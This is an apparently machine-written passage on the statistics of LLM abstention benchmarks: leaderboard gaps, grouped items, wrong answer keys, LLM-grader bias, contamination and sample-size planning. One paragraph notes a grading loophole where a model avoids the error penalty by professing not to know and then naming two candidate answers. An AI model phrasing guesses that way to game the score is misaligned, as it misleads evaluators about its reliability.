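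The gaps at the top of the newer version are larger. By early November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard had Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, and its score implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon leads because it makes far fewer errors. Claude Fable 5.1 would overtake it if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about 0.54, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.35.

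Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is unlikely to be luck. Even if the two models' results were unrelated, the standard error of their eight-point gap would be about 1.9 points, and it would be smaller if they tend to know the same things. Because Gemini 4 Carbon came first among more than 80 models, a Bonferroni correction for comparing it with each of the others raises the cutoff to about 3.4 standard errors, which the eight-point gap still exceeds. The six-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 also exceeds the cutoff if the two models' results are at least mildly correlated, as they usually are. The two-point gap between the Claude models is too small to show which is better, especially since the published scores are rounded.

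The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to abstention, because a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, so it must have abstained or given a partial answer on nearly every item it didn't get right.

Qwen3.5-9B has a reliability score of 0.570 on *Know2Guess*, compared with 0.540 for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. This score is the benchmark's own composite, not the statistical reliability discussed earlier. If it varied like the net score in the table, a gap of 0.031 on all 1,200 items would be at the threshold of statistical significance.

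### Related items

Questions about the same document or built from the same template often stand or fall together. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If items come in groups of m = 10 and the correlation between two items in the same group is ρ = 0.1, the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is 1.9. A benchmark of 6,000 items then gives about as much information as 3,160 independent items, and the smallest gap it can detect rises from 0.020 to 0.027.

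Grouping can affect real benchmarks much more. Miller found that accounting for it made standard errors 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. That is a design effect of 9.3, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,030 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which translates the same 250 mathematics problems into several languages, standard errors were 1.88 times as large. These figures are for one model's score. The effect on a paired comparison depends on the correlation between the models' differences, which may be lower because shared difficulty cancels.

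Adding items to existing groups has diminishing returns. Questions about G documents can't give more information than G/ρ unrelated questions, no matter how many an evaluator writes. With 50 documents and a ρ of 0.1, the limit is 500 unrelated questions. The 240 unanswerable items in *Know2Guess* come from families of templates. If there were 12 families of 20 items each and ρ were 0.3, those items would give as much information as about 36 unrelated ones.

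### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys are most common among the items that matter most for abstention. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) checked a factual benchmark with ten questions for each fact. It reviewed 237 facts for which four frontier models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 as low quality. Those 43 were less than 2% of all the facts but 18% of those reviewed. It then checked 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, and found three more errors. Because that sample is small, the true error rate among such facts could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

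A wrong answer key usually turns a correct answer into an error but doesn't affect an abstention. Suppose a model has a 52% chance of being right on the items it gambles on, so it should answer them under the net score. If 6% of the keys are wrong, it will appear to be right only 49% of the time, and abstaining will look better.

Wrong answer keys are a worse problem at high thresholds. If 12% of the keys are wrong, a model that always knows the answer will score only 88%, so answering will seem to be a mistake at a threshold of 0.9.

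### Grading errors

Benchmarks with written answers usually use a language model as the grader. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for the original AA-Omniscience because its grades matched those of human graders better than three alternatives' did. Artificial Analysis now uses GPT-5.6 Luna, and this change is another reason not to compare scores across versions.

Even detailed instructions leave room for inconsistency. Under the original grading prompt, "100.2 million" is correct when the key is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the key is 28. An admission of not knowing also counts as an abstention when it is followed by the names of two people who might be the answer. A model that phrased all its guesses this way could avoid the penalty for errors.

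If a grader favours the way one model phrases its answers, adding items won't remove the bias. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this using about 350,000 judgments by nine language models acting as judges. They scored replies from 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompts each, on a scale from 0 to 5. If S is the variance of the true differences between systems and J is the variance from judges favouring particular systems, the highest reliability that one judge can reach is

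S/(S + J)

With one judge from the full panel, adding items could not raise reliability above limits of 0.60 to 0.79 on the four sets of items. That panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With the six current judges, which Anand considers the more realistic panel, the limits were 0.80 to 0.93.

The limit also depends on the judges' task. It rose to 0.986 when judges chose the better of two replies instead of scoring each one, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. The limit for abstention benchmarks is probably higher than 0.79, because grading a short answer as right or wrong is less subjective than scoring it on a five-point scale. An evaluator can check this by having people or a second model regrade a sample.

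Repeating the grading may not reveal the problem. In Anand's study, the service for querying the models at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated judgments, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### Standard errors that are too small

Most published standard errors leave out variation from the choice of grader and prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimates that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, safety and political ideology, so the correct ones would be two to three times as large. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the range as 40% to 60%, citing the same research.

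That estimate doesn't carry over directly to factual questions. In the safety application, differences between judges and their disagreements over particular items accounted for about 60% of the variance. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, most of the variance came from the choice of items and less than 3% from the prompt. The prompt probably matters more for abstention, since adding one line sharply changed abstention rates in Moon's study.

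Kaplan found that most of the noise in a study of two small open models came from variability in the models rather than the judge. In that case, adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. In the safety application, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. A small pilot can show which source of noise is larger.

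### Contamination

A model that saw a question and its answer during training can answer correctly without the kind of knowledge the benchmark is supposed to measure. If the guessing model in the running example had memorized the answers to two in seven of the obscure items, it would get 50% of those items right instead of 30%, and its net score would no longer show a loss from guessing.

Keeping questions private reduces this risk. Half of FACTS Parametric is private, and Artificial Analysis publishes only a sample of its questions. On Artificial Analysis' version 1.1, the public and private scores of 86 models correlated at 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower. This shows the two sets were about equally hard at launch. It is weaker evidence against contamination, because the company had only just published the public questions. An average across 86 models could also hide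 a problem with one of them.

For a single model, comparing public and private scores can detect only severe contamination. With 600 public and 5,400 private questions, as in the original version, the gap has a standard error of about 3.7 points for a model that answers 67% of questions correctly and 24% incorrectly. The comparison would reliably detect only an advantage of about 10 points or more on the public questions.

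### Planning a test

An evaluator can plan a comparison in five steps:

1. Choose the threshold from the cost of an error.
2. Run a pilot to estimate the share of gambled items.
3. Choose the smallest fault worth detecting and calculate n.
4. Increase n to allow for grading errors and related items.
5. Write down the comparison before running the full test.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new version of a model guesses too much. A wrong answer loses three times as many points as a correct one earns, so the threshold is 0.75. In a pilot of 200 items, the new version answers 40 that the old one declines, and the two respond identically on the other 160. The share of gambled items, u, is therefore about 0.2.

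The new version gets 26 of those 40 items right, or 65%. This has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, so the pilot can't show whether the true chance is below 75%. The evaluator decides that a true chance of 65% is the mildest fault worth detecting, since it would lose 0.4 points per gambled item. The formula from earlier gives

n = (7.84/0.2) × [0.65 × 0.35/(0.75 − 0.65)² + 0.8] ≈ 920

Next, the evaluator checks a sample of graded answers by hand. Suppose bad answer keys and grading errors cause 5% of correct answers to be marked wrong and 1% of wrong answers to be marked correct. An answer with a true chance p of being correct is then marked correct with probability 0.01 + 0.94p. The threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.715, and the chance of 0.65 becomes 0.621. Using these values in the formula raises n to about 1,080.

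The evaluator also has to use 0.715 as the cutoff when analysing the results. Otherwise, a model that was right on 78% of the items it gambled on would appear to be right on 74% and to be guessing too much.

Finally, suppose the questions come in groups of five from the same document, with a ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 1.4.

| Allowing for | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Luck in the guesses and the choice of items | 920 |
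| Grading and answer-key errors as well | 1,080 |
| Related items as well | 1,510 |

SimpleQA Verified would be too short for this comparison. All of AA-Omniscience v1.1 would be long enough, but one of its domains would not.

The pilot's estimate of u, the share of gambled items, is also uncertain. If u were actually 15%, the test would need about 2,010 items instead of 1,510. Either way, about 300 items would be gambled, so the evaluator can keep adding items until 300 have been. This doesn't bias the result as long as the decision to stop depends only on which items the models answered, not on whether the answers were right.

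Before starting, the evaluator should record the model versions, prompts, threshold, grader, treatment of partial answers and significance test. With more than two models, the plan also needs a correction for the number of comparisons. The full test should use new items, since the evaluator has already seen the pilot's results. Kaplan recommends also comparing two separate runs of the same model. The true difference is then zero, so any sizeable gap means the test is noisier than the evaluator assumed.
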